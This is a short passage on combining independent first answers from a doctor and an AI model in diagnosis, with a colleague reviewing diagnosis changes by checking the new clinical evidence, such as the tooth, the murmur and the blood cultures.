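The doctor can have both independence and conversation if she and the model each record a first answer before discussing the case freely. If her final diagnosis differed from her first, a colleague could review the change. This would keep the ideas that come up in conversation, leave a record of both starting points and use a second doctor's time only for some patients.

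In the kidney trial, doctors without AI were right only 37% of the time, so a colleague who reviewed a change by simply judging the case again might undo many good changes. She would do better to check the new evidence behind the change. She could ask the patient about the tooth, listen for the murmur and look at the blood cultures before reading the model's argument for the diagnosis.
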